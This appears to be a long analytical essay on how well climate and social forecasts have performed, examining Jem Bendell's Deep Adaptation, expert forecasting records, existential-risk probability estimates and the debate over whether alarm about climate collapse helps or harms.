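heat gained = F − λT

Greenhouse gases trap extra heat, and the planet sends more heat to space for each degree it warms. The temperature keeps rising until the extra heat sent to space equals the extra heat trapped. Nobody can forecast the weather in Delhi on a particular day in 2060, but storms and heatwaves mostly move heat around, so they have little effect on the average temperature over decades.

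Scientists don't know λ exactly, which is why estimates of climate sensitivity vary, but they can test their models against the past. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, James Hansen and colleagues calculated that its haze would cool the world by about half a degree by late 1992, and the world cooled by roughly that much. Researchers can also study the climate of about three million years ago, when the air held about as much carbon dioxide as it does now and the planet was 2.5 to 4°C warmer than in the 19th century.

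Some facts about society are nearly as regular as physical ones. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and it had about 6.1 billion. But no law constrains political order the way the conservation of energy constrains temperature. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past behaviour can break down when policy changes, because people then behave differently. A forecast of Cyclone Sidr's death toll in 2007 based on Bangladesh's 1970 cyclone would have been roughly a hundred times too high, largely because Bangladeshis had responded to the earlier deaths by building shelters.

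People also react to forecasts, and their reactions can change the outcome. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything about it. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, so nobody can check that estimate. In 2022, food security analysts projected famine in parts of Somalia, but donors responded and the analysts never found conditions bad enough to declare one. The forecast did not come true, but it was one of the more useful of recent years. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, as when people who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, or governments that expect a rice shortage hoard it.

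Global collapse is even harder to forecast because it has never happened. Historians can compare hundreds of fallen states to estimate a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in similar cases. They have no such record for a world of eight billion people linked by trade.

Some physical changes are also hard to forecast. Nobody has measured a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, so forecasts of its timing vary almost as widely as political forecasts. Every temperature forecast also depends partly on social outcomes, because emissions depend on laws, prices and inventions. In 2010 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have about 180 gigawatts of solar power by 2024, but the world had already passed that level by early 2015.

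### How physical forecasts have done

Climate scientists can largely get around this problem after the event, by asking what a model would have predicted if its author had known the true emissions. Hausfather and three colleagues did so in 2020 for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. First they compared each projection directly with what happened, and 10 of the 17 matched within the margin of error. Then they compared the warming per unit of trapped heat:

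implied response = F₂ × (change in temperature ÷ change in trapped heat)

F₂ is the extra heat trapped by doubling carbon dioxide. This test separates the physics from the guesses about people, and 14 of the 17 matched on it.

When a temperature forecast fails, scientists can rerun the model with corrected inputs to see whether the physics was wrong. The middle scenario in Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated later warming by about half, mainly because it assumed far more methane, and more of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, than there turned out to be. Governments had signed a treaty to restrict those industrial gases only months earlier, and then went further than it required. The model's physics was about right. Nobody can check a forecast of collapse this way, because there is no agreed equation for how heat, hunger and debt bring down a government.

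Climate models project regional changes less accurately than the average global temperature. Summer heat extremes in western Europe have risen faster than in almost any model. Until about 2012, Arctic sea ice shrank faster than models projected, but it has shrunk much more slowly since. Most models also didn't reproduce the increase in the rate at which the planet gains heat, which is now about twice that of the mid-2000s. At the start of 2023, Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's climate modelling institute, and other forecasters underestimated that year's temperature by about 0.2°C.

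Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues at Tulane University checked a sea-level projection that the IPCC made in the mid-1990s. The projected rise over 30 years was almost 8 centimetres, close to the actual 9, but the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice by more than 2 centimetres. These surprises matter to the debate about collapse because people suffer from local heat and floods rather than from the global average. Most of the surprises have also been for the worse.

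### How social forecasts have done

The most famous failed forecasts concern famine. In 1967, William and Paul Paddock predicted in *Famine 1975!* that much of the poor world would soon starve. A year later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over". He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed several million people that decade. Ehrlich later argued that chronic hunger and the diseases it worsens had killed hundreds of millions over a longer period, but he had forecast something new, and chronic hunger was already common when he wrote.

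India had imported thousands of tonnes of improved wheat seed by 1966, before either book came out, and its wheat harvest roughly doubled within a few years. Defenders sometimes credit such warnings with preventing the famine, but it was earlier fears of hunger that helped to fund the breeding of that wheat. The Paddocks also urged the United States to stop sending food to countries they thought beyond saving, including India, and following that advice might have caused the famine they predicted.

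In 2005, researchers at the United Nations University in Bonn warned that up to 50 million people could be fleeing environmental damage by 2010. UNEP later posted a map on its website of where these refugees would come from, but removed it in 2011 after a journalist pointed out that the population had grown in several of the places marked. The forecast was never really testable, because nobody had agreed on who counts as a climate refugee. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre estimates that disasters displaced about 42 million people in 2010, which on a generous reading is close to the forecast. But many of them fled floods and soon went home, while the forecast was mainly about people driven out by gradual environmental decline.

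James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, wrote in 2006 that billions of people would die by the end of the century and that the few survivors would live in the Arctic. In 2012 he told MSNBC that he had been alarmist. He had expected much more warming by then, but temperatures had risen only slowly since 2000. Soon afterwards they began to climb steeply again. Lovelock had abandoned a social forecast because of about a dozen years of temperature data, and this reason was no stronger than his reason for making it.

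Experts' reassuring forecasts have been just as wrong as their alarming ones. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation, but the Shah fled five months later. In April 2007 the International Monetary Fund expected strong world growth to continue through 2008, but the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began that summer. An international index published in October 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic, but both then had some of the highest Covid-19 death rates in the rich world.

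The contrarian website Watts Up With That? keeps a *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline* that lists only failures, so it can't show how often climate predictions fail. Hausfather and his colleagues avoided this problem by setting a rule for which projections to include and scoring all of them. Nobody has done the same for forecasts of social disaster, some of which came true. In 1976 the French historian Emmanuel Todd predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, based partly on its rising infant mortality. In 2010 the scientist Peter Turchin forecast that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020. The failed forecasts by Ehrlich and Lovelock therefore show that eminent people can be confidently wrong about society, but they can't be used to estimate how often pessimists are wrong.

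### Jem Bendell and the claim of vindication

Jem Bendell's work is a useful test case because he has forecast both climate and social outcomes and now says that events have proved him right. *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018) told readers to reconsider their lives in the face of "an inevitable near-term social collapse due to climate change". Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published the paper himself after a journal's reviewers asked for major changes. His post announcing the paper (Bendell, 2018) quoted a reviewer who worried about presenting a scenario "as inevitable reality". By his count, the paper has been downloaded a million times.

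Bendell's "Deep Adaptation" begins with physical changes since 2014, such as shrinking Arctic ice and rising seas. Bendell called these changes non-linear, meaning that their rate isn't constant, and took this as a sign of runaway climate change that no longer depends on human emissions. He then moved to failing harvests, starvation and war, and told readers that he meant "in your own life". He wrote that water would stop coming out of their taps and that they would fear "being violently killed before starving to death".

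The most thorough criticism came from within the climate movement. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, wrote as scientists and as members of groups such as Extinction Rebellion. They accepted that some form of collapse is plausible if governments don't cut emissions drastically, but not that it is inevitable or near. Their objections to the climate science were specific:

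- **Arctic ice.** Bendell relied on Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge ocean physicist who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought it would add 50% to the warming from carbon dioxide. That would be about 0.4°C. Other research put the effect of ice-free summers at 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which had already happened.
- **Methane.** He suggested that frozen methane under the Arctic seabed was starting to escape. Permafrost and seabed deposits emit 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, while fossil fuels emit about 100 million.
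- **Non-linear change.** A change can be non-linear without being unstoppable. Someone who extrapolated a baby's growth would expect an 80-year-old to be 100 feet tall.

But the more serious gap was in how the paper linked climate to society. Nicholas and colleagues found that Bendell's paper neither defined collapse nor argued why a hotter climate would cause it within decades. The paper described collapse vividly but said very little about how it would happen. They also complained that it drew on Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist who in 2008 had predicted the end of civilisation by 2018. This was slightly unfair, since Bendell presented McPherson's belief in human extinction as one of several views and himself called extinction only "possible".

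In response to his critics, Bendell (2020) conceded two minor corrections but said that neither affected his main points. In an annotated reply on Lifeworth, he objected that he had never told people to give up on cutting emissions, and his original paper does call that work "more critical than ever".

In the revised edition of July 2020, Bendell conceded more. He described inevitable collapse as his belief and accepted that the paper "does not prove" it, because a proof would have to cover social, economic and political factors. He said his view of those factors came from an overview he hadn't published. He also added a definition of collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security and meaning. Pablo Servigne and other French writers on collapse defended him that summer, arguing that collapse is probable enough to justify preparing for it. That is a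 reasonable argument for preparation, but it doesn't prove that collapse is inevitable either.

In September 2026, Bendell claimed vindication in *The Alarmists Were Right and That Matters Now More Than Ever*. He lists a dozen claims from the original 2018 paper that climate scientists disputed at the time, and writes that they have gone "from contentious to near consensus". He had made the same case two years earlier in *Staying Curious During Collapse*, where he wrote that climate observations had borne out analyses like his. The first two rows of the table are the first two claims on his list, and the other rows are further claims from the 2018 paper.

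| Claim in 2018 | Record since | About |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise is accelerating | Right. The annual rise roughly doubled between 1993 and 2023 | Climate |
| Climate change is probably accelerating | Right about the warming, though cleaner air explains at least part of it | Climate |
| The IPCC assumes that seas rise at a constant rate | Wrong. Its 2013 report projected faster rises in every scenario | Climate science |
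| An ice-free Arctic summer will come within a few years (citing Wadhams) | Wrong. About 4.6 million square kilometres of ice remained at the 2025 minimum | Climate |
| Observed temperatures exceed what models predicted | Mostly wrong. Hausfather's review found no consistent bias | Climate |
| Society will collapse in the near term | Hasn't happened | Society |

Bendell deserves credit for the first two. Many climate scientists doubted for years that warming had sped up. His critics' advice not to read a trend into a few years of data was sound, but it would have led people to miss this one. But he overstates how isolated he was on sea level. Steven Nerem and colleagues had published satellite evidence of the acceleration in a leading journal in February 2018, five months before Bendell's paper appeared. Bendell's reasoning about warming was also only partly right. In 2018 he pointed to feedbacks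 that amplify heat. By his own account, he took up the effect of cleaner air later, and he warned about it at the 2022 UN climate summit.

He describes the twelve claims as "facts about climate change", so they can't confirm the paper's central forecast, which was about society. MinnPost (2018) explained that "near term" in the paper meant less than ten years, so on that reading the deadline is 2028.

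Bendell has since described collapse very differently. In *The Deep Adaptation Framework* (2026), he writes that a global collapse began around 2015 and may take a long time to unfold. He counts any irrecoverable decline as collapse, however slow, and says most people will experience it as a rising cost of living. He blames monopolies, monetary policy and wars as well as environmental damage.

A slow collapse, which Steel and colleagues also describe, is a coherent idea, but a forecast of one is almost impossible to test. Nobody can tell that a decline is irrecoverable while it is happening, and prices rise in healthy economies too. Bendell treats recent improvements in Africa and Latin America as a brief easing within a longer decline. The UN's Human Development Index, which he cites for these regions, combines income, schooling and life expectancy. It fell worldwide in 2020 and 2021, but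 by 2023 it was higher than in 2015. A collapse caused by monopolies and wars would also not confirm a forecast that climate change would cause one.

### Do scientists understate the danger?

Pessimists have reasonable grounds to distrust official reassurance. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer, compared past projections with later observations and argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear looking emotional, so they want stronger evidence before reporting an alarming result than a mild one. Political attacks make this worse, because scientists suffer more for overstating a danger than for understating it.

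The standard example is the main projection in the IPCC's 2007 report, that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because there was no agreement on how to model it. The report stated this omission, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

Hansen had made a similar complaint about "scientific reticence", and Bendell cites both to explain why he looked beyond the IPCC. Nicholas and colleagues agree that there is pressure towards moderation, but think the resulting errors are small. On the evidence so far, the size of the error depends on the subject. The IPCC's projections have been about right for global temperature, somewhat low for sea level and more clearly low for ice melt. A cautious reader should therefore expect more ice loss than the central estimate, perhaps much more.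 But this caution can't justify predicting the collapse of civilisation from a projected sea-level rise of half a metre.

Other incentives work in the opposite direction, because an individual researcher can gain attention from a frightening number even if a committee of hundreds will later tone it down. The same 2007 IPCC assessment also overstated a risk when it said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In *Climate determinism reborn*, Tol describes "something of a bidding war" over the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary harm from one more tonne of emissions. He suspects that the chance to prove a Nobel laureate wrong has tempted economists to relax their standards. He has no direct evidence of their motives and is a party to the dispute. But the retracted *Nature* paper shows that an alarming result can pass review with serious faults.

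The evidence that climate scientists err on the side of "least drama" also comes from physical science. Brysse and her colleagues didn't examine forecasts of war or state failure, and nobody has shown that the scholars who study those subjects tend to understate the risks.

### Reducing the future to climate

In his 2011 essay *Reducing the Future to Climate*, Mike Hulme explained why people confuse climate forecasts with social ones. He argued that climate models have acquired a special authority because they can make quantified projections for 2100 and nothing comparable exists for politics, culture or technology. Researchers who want to describe the future therefore start with the climate, which they can model, and hold much of the rest constant or leave it out. Hulme called this climate reductionism. It produces a picture of today's society in a future climate, which can seem to be a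 social forecast as precise as the temperature forecast even though that precision isn't justified.

*Climate Endgame* holds society constant in its map of heat and fragile states, which combines projected temperatures for 2070 with stability scores from 2021. Estimates of crop losses without any adaptation do the same. This method is sound for isolating the effects of climate, which many researchers explain is their aim, but it misleads when readers take the result as a prediction. Since Hulme wrote, researchers have improved on it by pairing climate projections with several different assumptions about population, wealth and cooperation, though someone still has to choose those assumptions.

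Optimists can also make the mistake of reducing the future to one variable. An economist does this with economic growth if they assume that incomes will grow by 2% a year until 2100 and then subtract the damage from warming.

Tol goes further than Hulme in his criticism, placing fear of catastrophe in a long tradition of climate determinism, the view that climate largely decides how societies fare. *Climate determinism reborn* shows that scholars have usually considered their own climate the best. Aristotle thought cold made Europeans spirited but unintelligent, Asians were clever but lacked spirit, and the Greeks, who lived between them, could rule the world. In the 14th century the historian Ibn Khaldun placed the ideal climate in his own region of North Africa, and in the 18th Montesquieu placed it in France. In 1915 the American geographer Ellsworth Huntington used climate to explain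 why people in the tropics supposedly had weak wills.

Tol counters that power has shifted between too many climates for any one of them to be its source. The cities that dominated the world at different times had average temperatures ranging from 8 to 28°C. Today there are rich and poor regions at almost every temperature, although the hottest places are more uniformly poor.

This is strong evidence against determinism as an account of the past. Tol then argues that anyone who thinks climate change could destroy an advanced civilisation must also think that climate made societies what they are. That doesn't follow, because someone could accept that institutions explain why Denmark is richer than Chad and still worry that several failed harvests in a row would overwhelm institutions in both. Steel and colleagues hold roughly this view, as does Kemp, whose book on collapse Tol calls more nuanced.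 The charge of determinism applies to people who infer collapse directly from a temperature, as some campaigners do with 3°C, but not to those who argue that warming adds to other strains.

### Who is an expert on collapse?

A forecast of collapse draws on several fields, and experts in any one of them can't vouch for the whole forecast. Physicists can estimate the warming, and agronomists and doctors can estimate what it would do to crops and bodies. Whether a government would survive the consequences is a question for political scientists, economists, historians and disaster managers.

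Bendell argues that this leaves a role for generalists, who can pick out the important findings from many fields and may see their significance better than specialists. He is right that somebody has to combine the findings, and climate scientists who reassure the public about society are also speaking outside their field. But a generalist still needs evidence from every field involved. The journal had asked him to build on existing scholarship about ecological collapse, and he replied that there was none in management studies. Two years later he wrote that he hadn't known about the wide field of research on societal collapse outside management studies. The revised paper recommends that research but doesn't incorporate it.

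Both sides also attribute their opponents' views to denial. Bendell thinks that environmental professionals resist the idea of collapse because their careers and sense of worth depend on believing that reform can work. A post on RealClimate suggests that alarmism, like the dismissal of climate science, can be a form of denial. Either explanation may be right about particular people, but a forecast can be correct even if someone made it for bad reasons.

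The best evidence on how well political experts forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between the 1980s and 2003, he collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked them how likely events were, such as a government falling or a war starting, and scored every forecast to avoid selecting only failures. The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't happen. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea, while those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better. Famous experts were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones.

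Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies and found ordinary volunteers who forecast consistently well. But most of the questions were about events less than a year away, and he has written that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance about five years out. Forecasts for 2070 are for a date much further ahead than any he has tested.

These results count equally against anyone who is certain of collapse, particularly someone with a single explanation for everything, and anyone who is certain that present institutions will cope, since Tetlock's experts were also wrong about "impossible" events. A forecaster who predicts every year that nothing will break down will usually be right and build up an excellent record, but will be wrong in any year when a breakdown happens.

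A more recent study by Tetlock and colleagues assessed forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a slow process that depends on visible programmes and materials. They were no better at predicting changes to national borders, which is much closer to forecasting the break-up of states. Within five years of the 1988 forecasts, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had all broken up.

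## Can anyone put a probability on collapse?

Forecasters have estimated the chance that humans will die out, or that a tenth of them will die within a few years, but neither is the same as global collapse. Their estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, and all depend heavily on judgement. A rough calculation for about 2.7°C of warming can put the chance of global collapse by 2100 anywhere from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 25, depending mainly on guesses about how governments would behave. People can still decide what to do without a precise figure, because even a chance of a few percent can justify expensive precautions.

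### The numbers that exist

The largest exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate, or "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of the world's people dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

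In the same year, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters about climate change in particular. *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) reports their estimates of the chance that climate change will be a necessary cause of human extinction, meaning that people would otherwise have survived. This would include extinction in a nuclear war that broke out only because of climate-driven food shortages.

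Two researchers have published personal estimates of the probability of "existential catastrophe", the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term covers extinction and a collapse from which people never recover, but not a collapse that ends after two centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses it. John Halstead gave his in a 2022 report that 19 experts reviewed, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*.

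Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), users estimate the chance of such a fall within any five-year period. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they estimate the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to climate change or geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). Multiplying the two answers gives a rough probability of a climate catastrophe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports a different figure from the same site, one that gives more weight to users with good track records.

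| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, from any cause, by 2100 | 9% (superforecasters), 20% (specialists) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people remain, from any cause, by 2100 | 1% (superforecasters), 6% (specialists) |
| Tamay, answers in August 2025 | Population falls by at least 10% within five years, from any cause, by 2100 | 35% |
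| Metaculus, two answers multiplied | The same, because of climate change or geoengineering | About 3.5% |
| *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, September 2023 | The same, weighted by track record | 0.00% |
| Good Judgment, 2022 | Extinction with climate change as a necessary cause | 1% by 2100, 3% by 2300 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
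| Halstead, 2022 | Existential catastrophe caused indirectly by climate change | 1 in 100,000 |

None of these events is global collapse as Steel and colleagues define it. A plague could kill a tenth of humanity without bringing down most governments, and a collapse that took a century might never kill that many people in any five-year period. Good Judgment's superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely but called societal collapse "another matter" and gave no probability for it.

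The highest figures in the table also cover every possible cause, including pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, so it is wrong to cite the specialists' 20% as the danger from warming. The closest thing to a climate figure for mass death is the 3.5% from Metaculus, which is very uncertain. Using the low ends of the two published ranges gives 0.2%, and the high ends give 23%. *Will climate change decimate humans before 2050?*, an online prediction market, gives an 8% chance of a 10% loss of population by 2050, but it had only 144 traders and counts falling birth rates as well as deaths.

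### How far to trust them

Forecasters in the same group can differ widely on very small probabilities. Good Judgment's combined estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%, but nearly all its forecasters answered between 0 and 1%, and the median of those answers was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. For extinction by 2300, one of the 26 forecasters answered 55%, which alone would add about two percentage points to a simple average.

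One of Good Judgment's forecasters guessed the chance of extinction from each of six causes other than climate change, and how often climate change would be a necessary condition. For nuclear war, the guesses were 1 in 1,000 and 10%. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gave 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000. The calculation is useful because readers can change any input and see how the result changes, but all twelve inputs are guesses.

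Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The format probably affects specialists and superforecasters less, but the institute hadn't tested this on them.

Who takes part also affects the results. About 42% of the tournament's specialists, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction. Just over half of the specialists dropped out. Both groups forecast about 2.6°C of warming by 2100, and they disagreed most about events that have never happened.

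Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. No one can yet say which side to trust, either. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions settled so far, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it found that people who answered them accurately were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did not. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, and they were too hopeful about some climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, about thirty times the true amount.

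Ord's and Halstead's estimates differ by a factor of 100. Ord said his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, a range one reader reasonably called surprisingly precise for such a subject. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has published two guesses at the indirect risk of extinction. One is about 1 in 10,000, and the other, quoted in *Climate change problem profile*, is about 1 in 1,000.

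In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord doesn't give a new number, but he writes that the risk has fallen since his book because emissions are on a lower path than people feared and the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He says people reduced the danger by cutting emissions, whereas the research on sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

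### Is catastrophe neglected?

In October 2022, the journal that had published *Climate Endgame* printed a letter from Burgess and colleagues disputing how much attention such risks should get, along with a reply. They agreed that researchers should study societal collapse and extinction, and that avoiding catastrophe should be a priority. But they denied that scientists neglect such outcomes, pointing out that RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the impacts sections of the last two IPCC assessments. They worried that more emphasis on extremes would crowd out research on more likely futures.

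In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A study that uses RCP8.5 to project maize yields doesn't assess whether a government would survive a famine. They used research that searched IPCC reports for mentions of particular temperatures to support their claim that high levels of warming are understudied.

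Both counts can be right, because a scientist can use a very high emissions scenario without discussing 4°C of warming, let alone social breakdown. Burgess and colleagues showed that extreme emissions scenarios are overrepresented, but not that researchers have studied collapse enough. Kemp and colleagues have the better case on that point, since hardly any of the numbers in the table come from research on how societies fail.

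The two sides also disagreed about which futures are plausible. *Climate Endgame* used a scenario in which the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. Burgess and colleagues called this implausible and proposed a lower path, with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming, as a realistic upper end. Kemp and colleagues agreed that such high emissions look unlikely but replied that the same temperatures could result from a more sensitive climate or from lower emissions that continue for longer. In Hausfather's later figures, the chance of passing 4°C rises steeply after 2100, which supports Kemp and colleagues' point about timing.

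Kemp and colleagues mainly objected that their critics had confused catastrophe with high temperatures. In their view, the outcome depends on at least five things: emissions, the planet's response, the direct impacts, how fragile societies are, and how people react. That is why *Climate Endgame* treated even 2°C as potentially disastrous for a fragile world. The GDP estimates that Burgess and colleagues cited can't refute this, because they assume that societies keep functioning. But the argument shows only that such a disaster is possible.

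### Does alarm do harm?

Burgess and colleagues warn that alarm about disaster can also cause harm, and they give historical examples. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. The researchers attribute up to 100 million coerced abortions, disproportionately of girls, to China's one-child policy. They also mention Sri Lanka's sudden ban on chemical fertiliser, the distress that many young people report, and far-right movements that use environmental fears to oppose immigration and aid.

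China is their strongest example. Song Jian, a missile scientist, calculated around 1980 that the country could have more than four billion people a century later if women kept having three children each. His projections helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy, although the birth rate had already fallen by more than half during the 1970s. The Sri Lankan case is weaker because the government was worried about pollution and short of foreign currency, not preparing for societal collapse.

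Kemp and colleagues answered with the example of nuclear winter. In 1983 American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any battlefield. The idea strengthened campaigns for disarmament, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said it had influenced him. Other researchers soon found that the cooling might be milder than the first models suggested, so an alarming forecast can help even if it is somewhat exaggerated. But the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to cut its arsenal, and nobody can tell how much the science contributed to the cuts.

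The two cases differ mainly in how governments acted on the forecast. China's leaders imposed a policy on people who had no say in it, while the nuclear powers negotiated limits on their own weapons. Kemp and colleagues similarly recommend involving the public in decisions about extreme risks. They also argue that false reassurance can lead to dangerous policy, and that open discussion would cause less distress than silence or "completely speculative doom mongering".

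### The five-layer calculation

The reply contains one numerical argument. Suppose each of the five layers has a 99% chance of turning out without catastrophe. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Kemp and colleagues round this to 5% and call it the chance of catastrophe "across the entire chain". The arithmetic is right if a failure in any one layer would cause a catastrophe. If all five layers have to fail, the chance is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

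They add that the layers are not in fact independent. Whether this makes the danger greater depends on which calculation applies. For example, the world might have a 1 in 50 chance of being badly governed, with each layer having a 50% chance of failing if it is and no chance of failing otherwise. Each layer would still fail 1% of the time overall, but the failures would tend to happen together.

| How the layers are related | At least one fails | All five fail |
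|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Bad government affects all of them | 1.9% | 1 in 1,600 |
| They always fail together | 1% | 1% |

When the layers' failures are linked, all of them are far more likely to fail together, but the chance that at least one fails is lower. If each of the five layers has a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed 5%, however the layers are related. Links between layers could push it above 5% only by raising the risk in some layers above 1%, as when a bad harvest makes war more likely.

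Neither calculation describes the real chain well. Very high emissions alone would not bring down a government if the climate proved insensitive to them or people were well protected. But a catastrophe might not require all five failures, since ordinary warming could do terrible damage in a fragile world whose governments reacted badly. The true structure is somewhere between "any" and "all", so the five layers alone can't narrow the probability much.

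The 1% is also an assumption. With 0.1% per layer, the chance of at least one failure is 0.5%, and with 5% per layer it is 23%. The number of layers is a choice too, and splitting the same chain into ten layers of 1% would nearly double the result. Kemp and colleagues offer the example only as a hypothetical. It is useful as a warning that several small risks can add up, but not as an estimate of the danger.

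### An open estimate

An estimate of global collapse needs steps that follow from one another, with a chance for each step given that the previous one has happened. One plausible route at about 2.7°C of warming goes through food:

1. **Shock.** By 2100, warming helps to cause a run of harvest failures too large for stored grain and trade to cover.
2. **Spread.** Hunger, export bans and war then bring down governments in many countries, including some large ones. This is roughly Steel and colleagues' broken world.
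3. **Global collapse.** Nearly all the remaining states fail too, and people abandon the large cities.

The chance of global collapse by this route is the product of the three probabilities. The illustrative inputs below represent the views of a confident optimist and a serious pessimist.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Spread, given the shock | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
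| Global collapse, given the spread | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| **Product** | **0.004% (1 in 25,000)** | **4% (1 in 25)** | **1,000** |

For the shock, Tigchelaar and colleagues' work implies that maize yields would fall in several countries at once fairly often at this level of warming if nobody adapted, but a shortage too big for the world's food stores would be rarer. The four food crises since 2007 offer a little guidance on the second step. They toppled only a few weak governments, but none was a shock of this size. The last step has no precedent. Most states survived both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, but none of those events coincided with a lasting change in the climate.

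The last step also has the largest effect on the result. With the other inputs kept low, raising the chance of a shock to its high value gives 1 in 6,250, raising the chance of spread gives 1 in 2,000, and raising the final step gives 1 in 1,250. Even if crop scientists and climate modellers could settle the chance of a shock exactly, the high estimate would still be 250 times the low one, so better climate models would do little to narrow the range for the probability of global collapse.

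Stopping after the second step gives a 0.4% to 20% chance of a broken world, which is at least five times as likely as global collapse with either set of inputs. These numbers apply if many simultaneous state failures count as "collapse".

This method can easily give an answer that is too low. It covers only one route to collapse, and a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation or a war between nuclear powers could start another. People may also set the probabilities of later steps too low because they forget that the world would probably be more fragile once the early steps had gone wrong. Adding a second route as dangerous as the first would roughly double the total, raising the high estimate to about 8%.

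A forecast that global collapse is likely requires much higher probabilities. With three steps, the probabilities would have to average about 80% for their product to exceed 50%. Anyone who believes global collapse is likely would have to explain why the largest and richest states would probably fail too.

### Acting without agreed odds

Economists usually judge a precaution by how much it reduces the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that this method can fail for climate change because the total may depend almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes.

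Suppose that each doubling of warming is one-eighth as likely as the last but does 16 times as much harm. Each doubling then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If each doubling were one-thirty-second as likely, it would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. Statisticians say a distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme, as in the first case.

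Weitzman argued that scientists can't firmly rule out very high climate sensitivity because they have limited evidence about how the climate responds. He also assumed that losing a dollar hurts far more when people have almost nothing left, so harm rises steeply as the world approaches ruin. Together these assumptions can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people place an unlimited value on avoiding the very worst outcome. People with those values would spend nearly everything to guard against any conceivable cause of ruin, including an asteroid strike, but nobody behaves this way. He also pointed out that if the planet turned out to be very sensitive to greenhouse gases, governments could see the early warming and cut emissions harder, unless the damage came too fast.

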